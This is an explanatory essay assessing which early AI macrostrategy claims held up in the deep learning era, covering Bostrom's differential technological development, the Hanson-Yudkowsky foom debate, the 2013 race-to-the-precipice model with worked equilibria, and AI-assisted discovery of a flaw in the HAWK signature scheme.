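# Early AI macrostrategy claims that held up through the deep learning era

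## What early AI macrostrategy was, and how to tell whether a claim held up

AI macrostrategy is research on how present actions on artificial intelligence could affect humanity's long-term future. Typical questions are whether advanced AI should arrive sooner or later, how far ahead the leading developer should be, and which results researchers should withhold. A small group of philosophers, economists and AI theorists studied these questions between about 2000 and 2017, before large language models existed and while most academics thought the subject eccentric. Some of what they wrote now reads like a description of the AI industry, while other parts were badly wrong.

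The broader term "macrostrategy" comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who spent two decades at Oxford. He used it for the study of how humanity's long-term prospects may depend on what people do today. Sandberg (2024), one of the longest-serving researchers at Bostrom's institute, also defines it in the institute's history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, as finding out which "crucial considerations" shape what is at stake for the future. Sandberg places the term in the institute's later years, and Bostrom used it publicly in his talk *Macrostrategy* (2016), so most of the early work predates the term.

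A crucial consideration is a fact or argument that changes which course of action looks best. In the talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) gave the example of a hiker with a map, a compass and a heavy load of water. The hiker works out how much water to pour away and which heading to take, then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, so the needle those plans relied on may point anywhere. For someone who wants to do the most good, Bostrom defined a crucial consideration more precisely as one that radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal.

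Such considerations can pile up and point in opposite directions, which Bostrom called a deliberation ladder. The example was funding for nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules:

1. Fund it, because it promises medicine and clean energy.
2. Don't, because it also promises new weapons of mass destruction.
3. Fund it after all, since somebody will build it anyway and responsible people had better get there first.
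4. Don't add money, since the responsible people are already ahead and more speed means less time to prepare.
5. Fund it at once, because nobody prepares seriously until a big project is under way, and a project that starts early, from a lower base, runs for longer.

Bostrom gave further steps and saw no reason to think the sequence ended with them. Each step reverses the advice by adding a fact, without refuting the facts in the step before it.

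### The people and places

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 with a three-year grant from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. At first the institute had three salaried researchers besides its director, and they worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because academic funders would pay for it. AI was one of several concerns. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about machines that far exceed human intelligence. By then the institute had turned towards AI. Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was brand new, spoke at its first AI conference in January 2011, and in 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe set up a programme there on AI governance.

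The institute had around 40 staff at its peak. It closed on 16 April 2024, after years of conflict with the Oxford philosophy faculty, which had frozen its hiring in 2020. Sandberg calls the history an "epitaph" and warns that it is not unbiased. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough, is a useful check on it. Ough interviewed former staff and tells much the same story, but he places more blame on the institute's own management.

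The other main centre was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's own account, its first goal was to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because it assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky soon decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to the problem of making such a system pursue goals that are good for humans, now called the alignment problem.

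Internet forums connected the two. The Oxford institute helped start a group blog, Overcoming Bias, in November 2006. It later became the personal blog of Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and an associate of the institute, and the discussion forum LessWrong grew out of it. Much early macrostrategy appeared there as blog posts and comments, years before any journal version, if one ever followed. That did little for its academic standing, but it left a public record with dates, including claims the writers might now regret.

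### What they expected, and what came

The best record of what this circle thought AI would look like is a debate between two of its members, Hanson and Yudkowsky. They argued on Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. MIRI published the whole exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden, runaway rise in one system's intelligence.

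Yudkowsky expected a seed AI, a program that reaches great intelligence by rewriting itself. This scenario was called a "brain in a box in a basement". The *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* describes a small team that finds some deep new insights, combines them with what others have published, and works in its basement until it has an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Yudkowsky guessed that about ten more major insights were needed. He thought hardware mattered little. In 2008 he roughly estimated that a mind as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer of the day, or perhaps one from 1996.

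Yudkowsky told the 2011 audience, to laughter, that the Singularity Institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs. Governments played little part in the plan. When asked about state secrecy, Yudkowsky said that government attempts to develop AI had so far failed, though this might change over the next few decades.

Hanson thought this scenario was possible and worth having someone study, but unlikely. In his view, innovation comes from thousands of small improvements spread over a large community, so a team working alone falls behind. If machines were to gain human abilities, he thought the most likely route was whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running a model of it in software. Oxford researchers took the idea seriously, and Sandberg and Bostrom published a technical roadmap there in 2008. Hanson did see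 one reason to worry that emulation could bring sudden change. An emulation is useless until it is correct, and then it works as well as a person. If computing were cheap by then, the first lab to succeed could run a great many copies very fast.

Bostrom made a weaker claim in *Superintelligence*. He wrote that an emulation project would have to be large, but that building AI might take either a very large research programme or only a small group, and that "a lone hacker scenario cannot be excluded either."

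AI developed differently from all of this. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals at recognising images. It stood out more for its size than for any new algorithm, and its makers reached that size by training it on graphics chips. Over the next eight years the computing power used for training runs doubled about every six months, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later essay that checks the debate's predictions one by one. AI designs became less varied until most systems used one type of network, the transformer. Commercial laboratories such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, rather than basement projects, trained ever larger transformers on ever more text, without needing to scan a brain. They sold access to these models as chatbots, then turned them into agents, systems that carry out long tasks with software tools.

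By that essay's scoring, Yudkowsky was right that AI would come before emulation, and right to dismiss Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts that Hanson thought promising. Hanson was right that designs would converge, that one project's improvements would carry over to others, and that hardware would matter a great deal. The essay's overall verdict is that Hanson did a little better, with room for disagreement over how to weigh the topics. That seems fair on the narrow questions, but neither forecast centred on what happened, which was companies spending billions on chips to train a single network and then renting it out to the public.

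The people who made strategic claims in those same years also held a technical picture that turned out mostly wrong, so one would expect their strategic claims to have failed too. Several did, and a later section covers them. Six seem to be exceptions.

### The six claims

- Order of arrival. Bostrom argued in 2002 for differential technological development, which means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones.
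- Races. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model in 2013 in which developers who compete to finish first cut their safety precautions.
- Release. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg described in 2016 the unilateralist's curse: when any one of many well-meaning actors can take a step alone, somebody takes it more often than is good.
- Security. Bostrom warned in 2014 that states might try to get hold of other countries' AI projects by espionage and theft, so that developers would need strong protection.
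- Computing hardware. Bostrom argued in 2014 that the supply of computing power is a lever on AI, and that slower progress in hardware would probably be safer.
- States. Bostrom expected in 2014 that governments would step in and try to take over any project on their soil that seemed close to superintelligence.

These claims are not equally precise. The hardware claim in particular began as a view about the pace of AI development. Bostrom argued that faster computers would bring AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare, and would let people build it with less understanding of what they were doing. The idea that a government might decide who gets the chips goes beyond this argument.

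### Four questions to put to each claim

Old predictions can easily look good when they are chosen after the fact. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* guards against this by reviewing everything in one long document that events have since tested, and by asking of each disagreement whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened. The six claims above were not chosen this way. They stand out today because they seem to have come true, so they cannot by themselves show how often this circle was right. A reader can still check whether each claim held up, mainly by asking whether someone stated it before 2018, whether it could have proved wrong, whether its mechanism still operates, and whether the advice people drew from it still stands.

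The cut-off matters because the field changed around then. Sandberg describes 2017 as the point at which AI governance had a name, a plan and a home, with Dafoe's new programme and the research agenda that followed. Later writers could also watch large language models grow. The cut-off is still generous. Since about 2012, the start of the deep learning era, AI has advanced mainly by training large neural networks on growing amounts of data and computing power. Someone writing in 2016 had seen four years of this, and deserves less credit for foresight than someone writing in 2002.

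A claim has held up only if it could have failed, so it is a warning sign when a claim is too easy to agree with. In *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), Miles Brundage, then a doctoral researcher, reviewed Bostrom's book. He found its principle of differential technological development "hard to disagree with" but complained that the book gave little idea of which technologies to speed up or slow down, or how.

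A claim probably took a risk if an informed person at the time believed the opposite. The claims about hardware and states both meet that standard, because people within the same small circle held opposing views. Yudkowsky thought a 1996 desktop could run a human-level mind, in which case control over advanced chips would matter very little. The opposing view on states was that governments would go on achieving nothing in AI, which would have made studying their behavior pointless.

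A claim's mechanism is the chain of causes that was supposed to produce the predicted result. A prediction can come true through a different chain. If governments regulate AI heavily only because voters worry about jobs and children, then the forecast that states would get involved was correct, but the reasoning behind it, that states would see advanced AI as a source of decisive power, remains untested. A mechanism may also be at work while something stronger hides its effect. Testing a mechanism therefore requires evidence about the steps in between. For the race model, that means evidence that developers gave up precautions because a rival was close, not just that companies compete and accidents occur.

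Advice needs a separate question because it depends not only on the mechanism but also on who is acting, what they can do, and what everyone else is doing, all of which change faster than the underlying incentives. The clearest example is MIRI, which has believed since about 2003 that smarter-than-human AI will be a disaster unless somebody first solves alignment, but has repeatedly changed its view of what to do about it. In 2006 it was still asking for money to build a self-improving AI itself. It then focused mainly on building a community, on mathematical theory from 2013, and on engineering from 2017. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities, and MIRI (2024) now holds that catastrophe is extremely likely unless governments act together to suspend frontier AI research.

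Bostrom's 2014 talk has a smaller example. Bostrom was asked how far ahead of the second team one would want the first successful AI project to be. His best guess was many years, so that the leader could slow down near the end and add safety measures. The mechanism is that a close race leaves no time for caution. The advice also assumes that such a lead is possible and that the leader will use it for safety. Where several companies are within months of one another, the same mechanism may instead be a reason for an agreement among rivals, or for rules that bind all of them, and a company that tries to gain a long lead could make the race worse.

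## Differential technological development: influencing the order in which technologies arrive

The oldest of the six claims comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which catalogues ways humanity might die out. The catalogue includes nuclear war, engineered viruses and badly programmed superintelligence, but Bostrom put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology at the top of his rough ranking. He imagined bacteria-sized robots that copy themselves and eat the biosphere, and he thought building one would be considerably easier than building a defence against it. In section 9.4, he therefore considered what anyone can usefully do if an attack is likely to become possible before the means of stopping it.

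### The argument of 2002

Bostrom began by arguing that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to prevent, because the world has many independent powers and fairly little surveillance. He was surest of this for technologies that need no rare materials or large manufacturing plants. An imperfect ban may still be good enough if violations do limited damage, as when a few factories go on making ozone-destroying chemicals. But a single violation of a ban on self-replicating weapons could kill everyone, so the danger remains even if nearly everyone obeys.

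People can influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. Bostrom therefore wanted to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the protective ones. In nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers are able to attack, since it is very hard to stop a technology from spreading once many people share it. In biotechnology, he wanted governments to promote vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to hold back biological weapons for as long as they can. He considered work that helps attack and defence equally to be neutral, unless a responsible country gained a lead over potential enemies by doing it.

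Slowing dangerous technologies was as much a part of his idea as encouraging beneficial ones, and it could involve violence. In the section just before, he argued that if a state refused to join a scheme to control a deadly form of nanotechnology, other states might have to use force to stop the technology spreading until reliable countermeasures were ready.

In the same section, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting", which now looks surprising. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early would reduce other risks. A superintelligence could advise on policy. It could also speed up nanotechnology, shortening the dangerous interval between the first destructive replicators and adequate defences. Getting nanotechnology first, however, would do little to make superintelligence safer. The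 main exception he saw was that nanotechnology would help greatly with uploading human minds, if it was important to reach superintelligence that way.

### Do bans leak?

The first step of this argument was a risky claim, because informed people believed the opposite. Two years earlier, the computer scientist Bill Joy had argued in *Wired* that scientists should give up the most dangerous lines of research.

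Sandberg's book chapter *Differential Technology Development* compares past attempts to ban or restrict technologies, and the record mostly supports Bostrom. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it. The US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s and failed, since code is easy to send across borders. Decades of drug prohibition have held back scientific research on the drugs more than their production or use. The evidence against Bostrom includes the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which states agreed before any army had used them in battle, and the ban in most countries on human reproductive cloning, which hardly anyone wants. Sandberg found no ban that was completely effective, but he concludes that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people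 want it, or when one authority decides. They tend to fail when the technology can be developed cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong and when many parties are involved.

Advanced AI has features from both lists. Training a leading model requires huge, visible data centres, but the incentives to develop advanced AI are very strong, and many companies and states are involved.

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024), a physicist who writes about technological risk, argues that Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly. He points out that people have good reason to fit locks even though a lock will not stop a determined burglar. His example is nuclear power, where opponents never won a general ban but raised costs so much that some kinds of reactor may never have got past the design stage. This also weakens the idea that a technology's commercial potential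 is fixed, since public hostility can destroy it. The objection undermines Bostrom's tone more than his conclusion, because an imperfect ban that delays developers by ten years is a way of changing the order in which technologies arrive, which is what he recommended.

### A worked timeline

Suppose an attack becomes possible in year 5 and the defence against it in year 8, leaving three years without a defence. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10% in each of those years, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Delaying the attack to year 7 or bringing the defence forward to year 6 would leave only one year without a defence and reduce the risk to 10%.

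The two policies need different amounts of cooperation, even though they look equal on paper. Suppose ten countries could develop the attack, and each is 90% likely to keep an agreement not to. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten comply is only about 35%. A defence needs just one willing funder. If ten possible funders are each 10% likely to pay, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. Sandberg makes the same point without numbers. When many people judge a project separately, somebody is likely to go ahead, which is bad if the project is harmful and good if it is protective. He adds that researchers welcome new money and fight cuts, so speeding up research also meets less resistance than slowing it down.

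Money can shorten research only so far. If no amount of it would produce the defence before year 7, only delaying the attack technology can close the rest of the gap. But the delay also makes people wait longer for any peaceful uses of that technology.

The same timeline can illustrate Bostrom's case for early superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives in year 4 and makes all research four times as fast, the attack that was one year away takes three months, and the defence that was four years away takes one year. The dangerous period falls from three years to nine months, although the attack still comes first. But this assumes that both sides benefit equally, which Nielsen objects nobody can take for granted. If only the attackers' work speeds up, the dangerous period grows to three years and nine months. The timeline also leaves out the chance that the superintelligence itself causes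 the catastrophe.

### How the advice on AI changed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave that chance far more weight, and so preferred slower hardware progress. *Superintelligence 27*, notes on the relevant chapter for an online reading group, traces much of this view to a comparison between two kinds of risk. A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a certain condition, such as having nuclear weapons and no superintelligence. A step risk comes once, with a transition such as switching on the first superintelligence. Bostrom judged the state risks of waiting to be low compared with the step risk of AI.

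Nobody knows the right numbers for this trade-off, but hypothetical ones illustrate it. Suppose another year of safety research would make the AI transition one percentage point less dangerous. Waiting that year is worth it if the chance of an unrelated disaster in the meantime is 0.2%, but not if it is 2%. In 2002 Bostrom ranked nanotechnology above AI as a threat, which weighed against waiting. Nielsen wonders how far such judgements follow whatever people are worrying about at the time. Around 2002 many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and fewer about superintelligence, and by 2024 it was the other way round.

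The principle itself then moved into mainstream technology policy. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, took clean energy as their model, because governments had deliberately advanced it to reduce the harm from fossil fuels. They also answered part of Brundage's complaint that Bostrom had not said which technologies to speed up. They named three kinds, which Sandberg's chapter illustrates:

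- Safety technologies change the dangerous thing itself, as electronic locks on nuclear weapons do.
- Defensive technologies leave it as it is and reduce the harm, like seat belts.
- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, like solar panels in place of coal.

*Differential technology development* sets two conditions: somebody must be able to foresee a technology's effects, and somebody must be able to change its timing. The first version proposed a "principle" for responsible innovation and said it could help even late in the spread of a harmful technology. The more modest revision of December 2023 calls it one "lens" among others for generating policy options, which would then need wider scrutiny.

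Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, brought the idea to a much larger audience. His essay *My techno-optimism* was a reply to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Buterin called his position d/acc, where the "d" stands for several words, including defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He wanted people to build technologies that favour defence without giving more power to a central authority. This departs from Bostrom, who in 2002 recommended surveillance as a way to reduce risk, while admitting in a note that dictators could use it too. Buterin thinks the danger often comes from the central authority itself. The Center for AI Safety's *Defensive Accelerationism*, a newsletter summary of the essay, mentions his worry that AI would help brutal regimes watch and control large populations.

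Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, conceded that his 2023 essay had offered no specific way to slow dangerous technologies. AI safety researchers had told him that building defences would be a fine plan with half a century to spare, but that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. He called this the most compelling argument against his essay. In response to these short timelines, he returned to the part of Bostrom's idea that calls for slowing dangerous technologies. He proposed legal liability for those who use, deploy or develop AI, and perhaps for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks. If that proved too weak, he wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. In one design, industrial AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies signed their approval every week.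 A signature would cover all such chips or none, so nobody could exempt a favoured company.

Bostrom's position shifted again in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He considers the interests of people who already exist, all of whom will die without a major medical advance, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting for their sake. Under many assumptions, the best course would be to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads this as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper is less of a reversal than it looks, because much of the difference comes from whose interests Bostrom counts, and he had already noted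 in 2014 that concern for people now alive favours speed.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Bostrom started from the same premise in 2002 but gave the opposite advice about timing.

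So people can use the same principle to argue for getting superintelligence early, getting it late, or hurrying towards it and pausing at the end. Policymakers can use it to decide which quantities to compare, but people who disagree about those quantities will disagree about AI as much as they did before. Any credit for the 2002 paper has to be for the mechanism, because even its own author later moved away from its advice on AI.

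### The HAWK flaw

Cryptography is an unusually clear case of people building a defence before the attack exists. A large quantum computer could break most of the digital signatures now in use, which prove that a message or website is genuine. Nobody has built such a computer, but work on replacements is well under way, and Sandberg calls quantum-safe encryption a clear example of differential technological development. In 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for more signature schemes that would survive quantum computers. By 2026 one candidate, HAWK, had passed two rounds of expert review over two years.

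Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model then found a flaw in HAWK, working with one researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. HAWK relies on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack if anyone could find one efficiently, and the model found one. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

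The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For the small version, HAWK-256, the expected work to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended strength, which would remove much of its appeal. Anthropic told the designers in June and published on 28 July. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day (The Hacker News, 2026).

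No user had to replace anything, because nobody had deployed HAWK. If the same flaw had come to light after ten years of use, attackers could have exploited it while users were still switching. Avoiding that is the benefit Bostrom's mechanism predicts. AI was not essential to it, however, since human cryptographers had caught serious flaws in earlier candidates in time, including one candidate that they could break completely in an hour on a laptop. AI changed the price and the amount of expertise required to find such flaws, but it did so for attackers too, and a criminal group can also afford $100,000.

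The order of events depended on who had the capability first, which in this case was a company that chose to examine an undeployed scheme and warn its designers. Anthropic itself asks what researchers should do if a model breaks a system that people already rely on. Checking what AI finds is also becoming a bottleneck. Claude took a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that the attack was correct. In ordinary software, AI already finds bugs faster than people can verify and repair them, and the dangerous period continues until defenders fix the flaws they know about.

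Funders have begun to support the idea more generally. Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found start-ups, set up a "def/acc" programme, which 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, advertised alongside its interview with Buterin. In his 2025 essay, Buterin pointed to progress on open-source vaccines and growing interest in clean indoor air. These are signs of activity, but they don't establish that such funding changed the order in which technologies arrived. Somebody would have to estimate when each defence would have arrived without the funding, which is much harder than measuring activity.

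### Can anyone sort technologies, or steer them?

Policymakers who want defensive technologies to arrive before offensive ones have to know which are which, and Nielsen doubts that people can tell. A missile shield protects cities, but a country that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to strike first. A vaccine can protect an aggressor's own population while a disease spreads among its enemies. Nielsen has heard well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" defensive, since they might help humans keep up with AI, and others call them "obviously" offensive, since a company or government might use them to control people.

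Sandberg accepts that such judgements are often unreliable. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no use for it, and American engineers later drew on it for the stealth bomber. But he thinks some cases are clear enough to act on. Prediction is easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. A fix is also more likely to work if it acts directly on the problem, as a seat belt does. General-purpose technologies are among the hardest to judge, and AI is the most general-purpose technology today. For example, the work that produced the HAWK attack was also a helpful security review.

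This objection is strong against any attempt to label AI research as a whole. It is weaker against Bostrom's claim about nanotechnology that defences should be in place before many independent powers have the means of attack. That claim is partly about who gets access first, and a developer can give defenders a dual-use capability some months before everyone else without deciding whether the capability is good or bad.

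A related worry is that safety research also speeds up the development of powerful AI. The usual example is training language models on human ratings. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop the method so that AI systems would do what people want, but it also helped make chatbots a commercial success. If, on the timeline above, powerful AI arrives in year 5 and a reliable way of controlling it in year 8, research that brings the control method forward by two years and AI by one still shortens the dangerous period from three years to two. Research that brings AI forward by three years and the control method by two does harm, because it lengthens that period to four years. A safety researcher can therefore accept some acceleration of AI if the control method is brought forward by more, but usually has no good way to measure either effect.

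Some critics doubt that anyone can steer technological development, because if a technology is possible and useful, somebody will develop it whatever a particular funder does. Bostrom answered in 2014 that even if every important technology arrives eventually, it still matters when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. *Differential technological development*, an online introduction to the idea, quotes this passage and his footnote on a double standard. Scientists often say that cutting funding is futile because others will do the work anyway, but they almost never say that increasing funding is futile for the same reason.

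History gives this reply some support. Sandberg notes that many inventions were possible long before anyone made them, and he sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. Deliberate effort has also made some technologies arrive sooner. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total shipped, so ten doublings cut it to roughly a tenth, and sustained interest in clean energy helped keep shipments growing. But solar power took decades to become competitive. The Manhattan and Apollo projects were faster, and Sandberg estimates that each probably brought its technology forward by at least a decade, at the cost of a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Nobody has yet spent on that scale on defences against AI, while companies already spend many billions a year on making AI more capable.

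## How a race can lower safety: the 2013 model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show how teams that all prefer a safe outcome can still neglect precautions, because each hopes to build the first AI. The eight-page technical report assumes that the first true AI will be so powerful that finishing first matters enormously, and that neglecting precautions makes a disaster more likely. The model resembles older economic models of patent races, but adds a disaster that harms everyone. Of the six early claims, this one is the most precise, so a reader can change one assumption at a time and see which results still hold.

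### The rules of the race

The model has n teams. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

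A team's temptation to skip safety precautions depends on two numbers. The first, µ, measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 10, a team that drops all its precautions gains at most one point, while abilities differ by up to ten. If µ is 0.1, a reckless team can overtake almost any rival. The second, enmity (e), measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

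"Racing to the Precipice" looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone, in three cases: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows them all. The paper considered the first case close to AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would lead to it.

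### Finding the equilibrium

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all teams choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. One team then lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team, and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/µ.
- If it was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/n, its AI is now less likely to work. That costs ε/n.

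In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en). The risk of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

For example, with two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team can expect a payoff of 0.50 if both are completely safe. A team that cuts its safety to about 0.82 while its rival stays at 1 can expect 0.54. The rival's best reply is to cut its own safety to about 0.70, the best reply to that is about 0.62, and so on down to a safety of 0.50, where neither team gains by going lower. Each team can then expect a payoff of only 0.25.

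When each team knows only its own capability, x, weaker teams take more risk than stronger ones. A team's safety is x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when µ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

When every team's capability is public, only the gap, Δ, between the leader and the runner-up matters. To match the leader's score, the runner-up must set its safety Δ lower than the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, winning is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up has no reason to compete as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. With a gap of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% risk of disaster at e = 1 and a 40% risk at e = 0.5.

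The average gap is µ/(n+1), so the overall risk is 1 − µ/(e(n+1)) when µ is below e. When µ is larger, some gaps are wide enough to allow complete safety, and the risk is (µ−e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n+1)µⁿ) − µ/(e(n+1)) + 1.

The risks of disaster at µ = 1 are as follows:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
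| 5 teams, e = 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

These are not forecasts. The model equates a complete lack of precautions with certain disaster, so only the comparisons between cases mean anything.

### The expected results

Less enmity (e) between teams always lowers the risk, and so does a technology in which ability counts for more than risk-taking (a higher µ). More teams usually raise the risk, except when µ is high and teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

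Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested that teams build trust, share discoveries, agree on common aims or merge, and that funders favour lines of research in which recklessness gives a team little advantage.

Later models mostly agree with the 2013 one. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found that above a certain number of firms, companies race to build human-level AI even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. It also found that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026) lists competitive underinvestment in safety among "familiar mechanisms". These modellers mostly start from the same trade-off between safety and speed, and their agreement is no evidence about how companies behave. The 2013 results were also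 easy to agree with from the start, and the paper itself called them intuitive.

### Does knowing more make the race more dangerous?

"Racing to the Precipice" describes its result about information as surprising. In every row of the table, teams are safest when they know nothing about their own capabilities or their rivals'. A team has more to gain from cutting corners on safety if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind.

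Whether public or private knowledge is more dangerous depends on the other parameters. Public knowledge is safer at e = 0.5 in the table, but private knowledge is safer when µ and enmity are both high. With two teams, µ = 10 and e = 1, the risk is about 1.3% if each team knows only its own capability and 9.7% if each also knows the other's. With private knowledge, a disaster requires every team to be weak, because otherwise a stronger and more careful team wins, whereas with public knowledge it only requires the top two teams to be close in capability.

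This claim was riskier and has needed more correction. In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck to a race between two states. If their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the result approaches the 2013 model.

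They confirmed that total ignorance is never more dangerous than private knowledge, but found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In one example with strong enmity, the order switched when decisiveness reached m = 6. In less decisive races, two close rivals have little reason to drop their precautions because doing so barely improves their odds.

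One of their historical examples suggests how secrecy can do harm. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build intercontinental missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, when it had 40 itself. The comparison is loose, since building more missiles is different from taking fewer precautions, but the example shows a country racing because it wrongly thought it was behind.

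In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe questioned whether close races are the most dangerous. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time, and the one behind may catch up. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the one behind waits until it has caught up before using the risky technology. If they are bitter enemies and the one behind is fairly capable, it takes the risk while still behind, and the danger falls if it catches up. In the 2013 model with public knowledge, narrowing the gap never reduces the danger. In both models, greater enmity never makes a race safer. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which used human players, those who were behind chose unsafe development more often.

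### The trust dilemma

In the two-team example, a team gains by cutting corners even if its rival is completely safe. Game theorists call a situation a prisoner's dilemma when the selfish choice is better whatever the other side does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this as a central idea behind calls to race, and rejects it, partly because one side's racing makes the other more likely to race.

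Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, proposed a different game for the United States and China. People who want the US to race to superintelligence assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument, but argue that it makes the race extremely dangerous. A rival might attack the data centres before the project is finished. Losing control of a system that can defeat any army would threaten the state that built it. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge could use the system against their own democracy.

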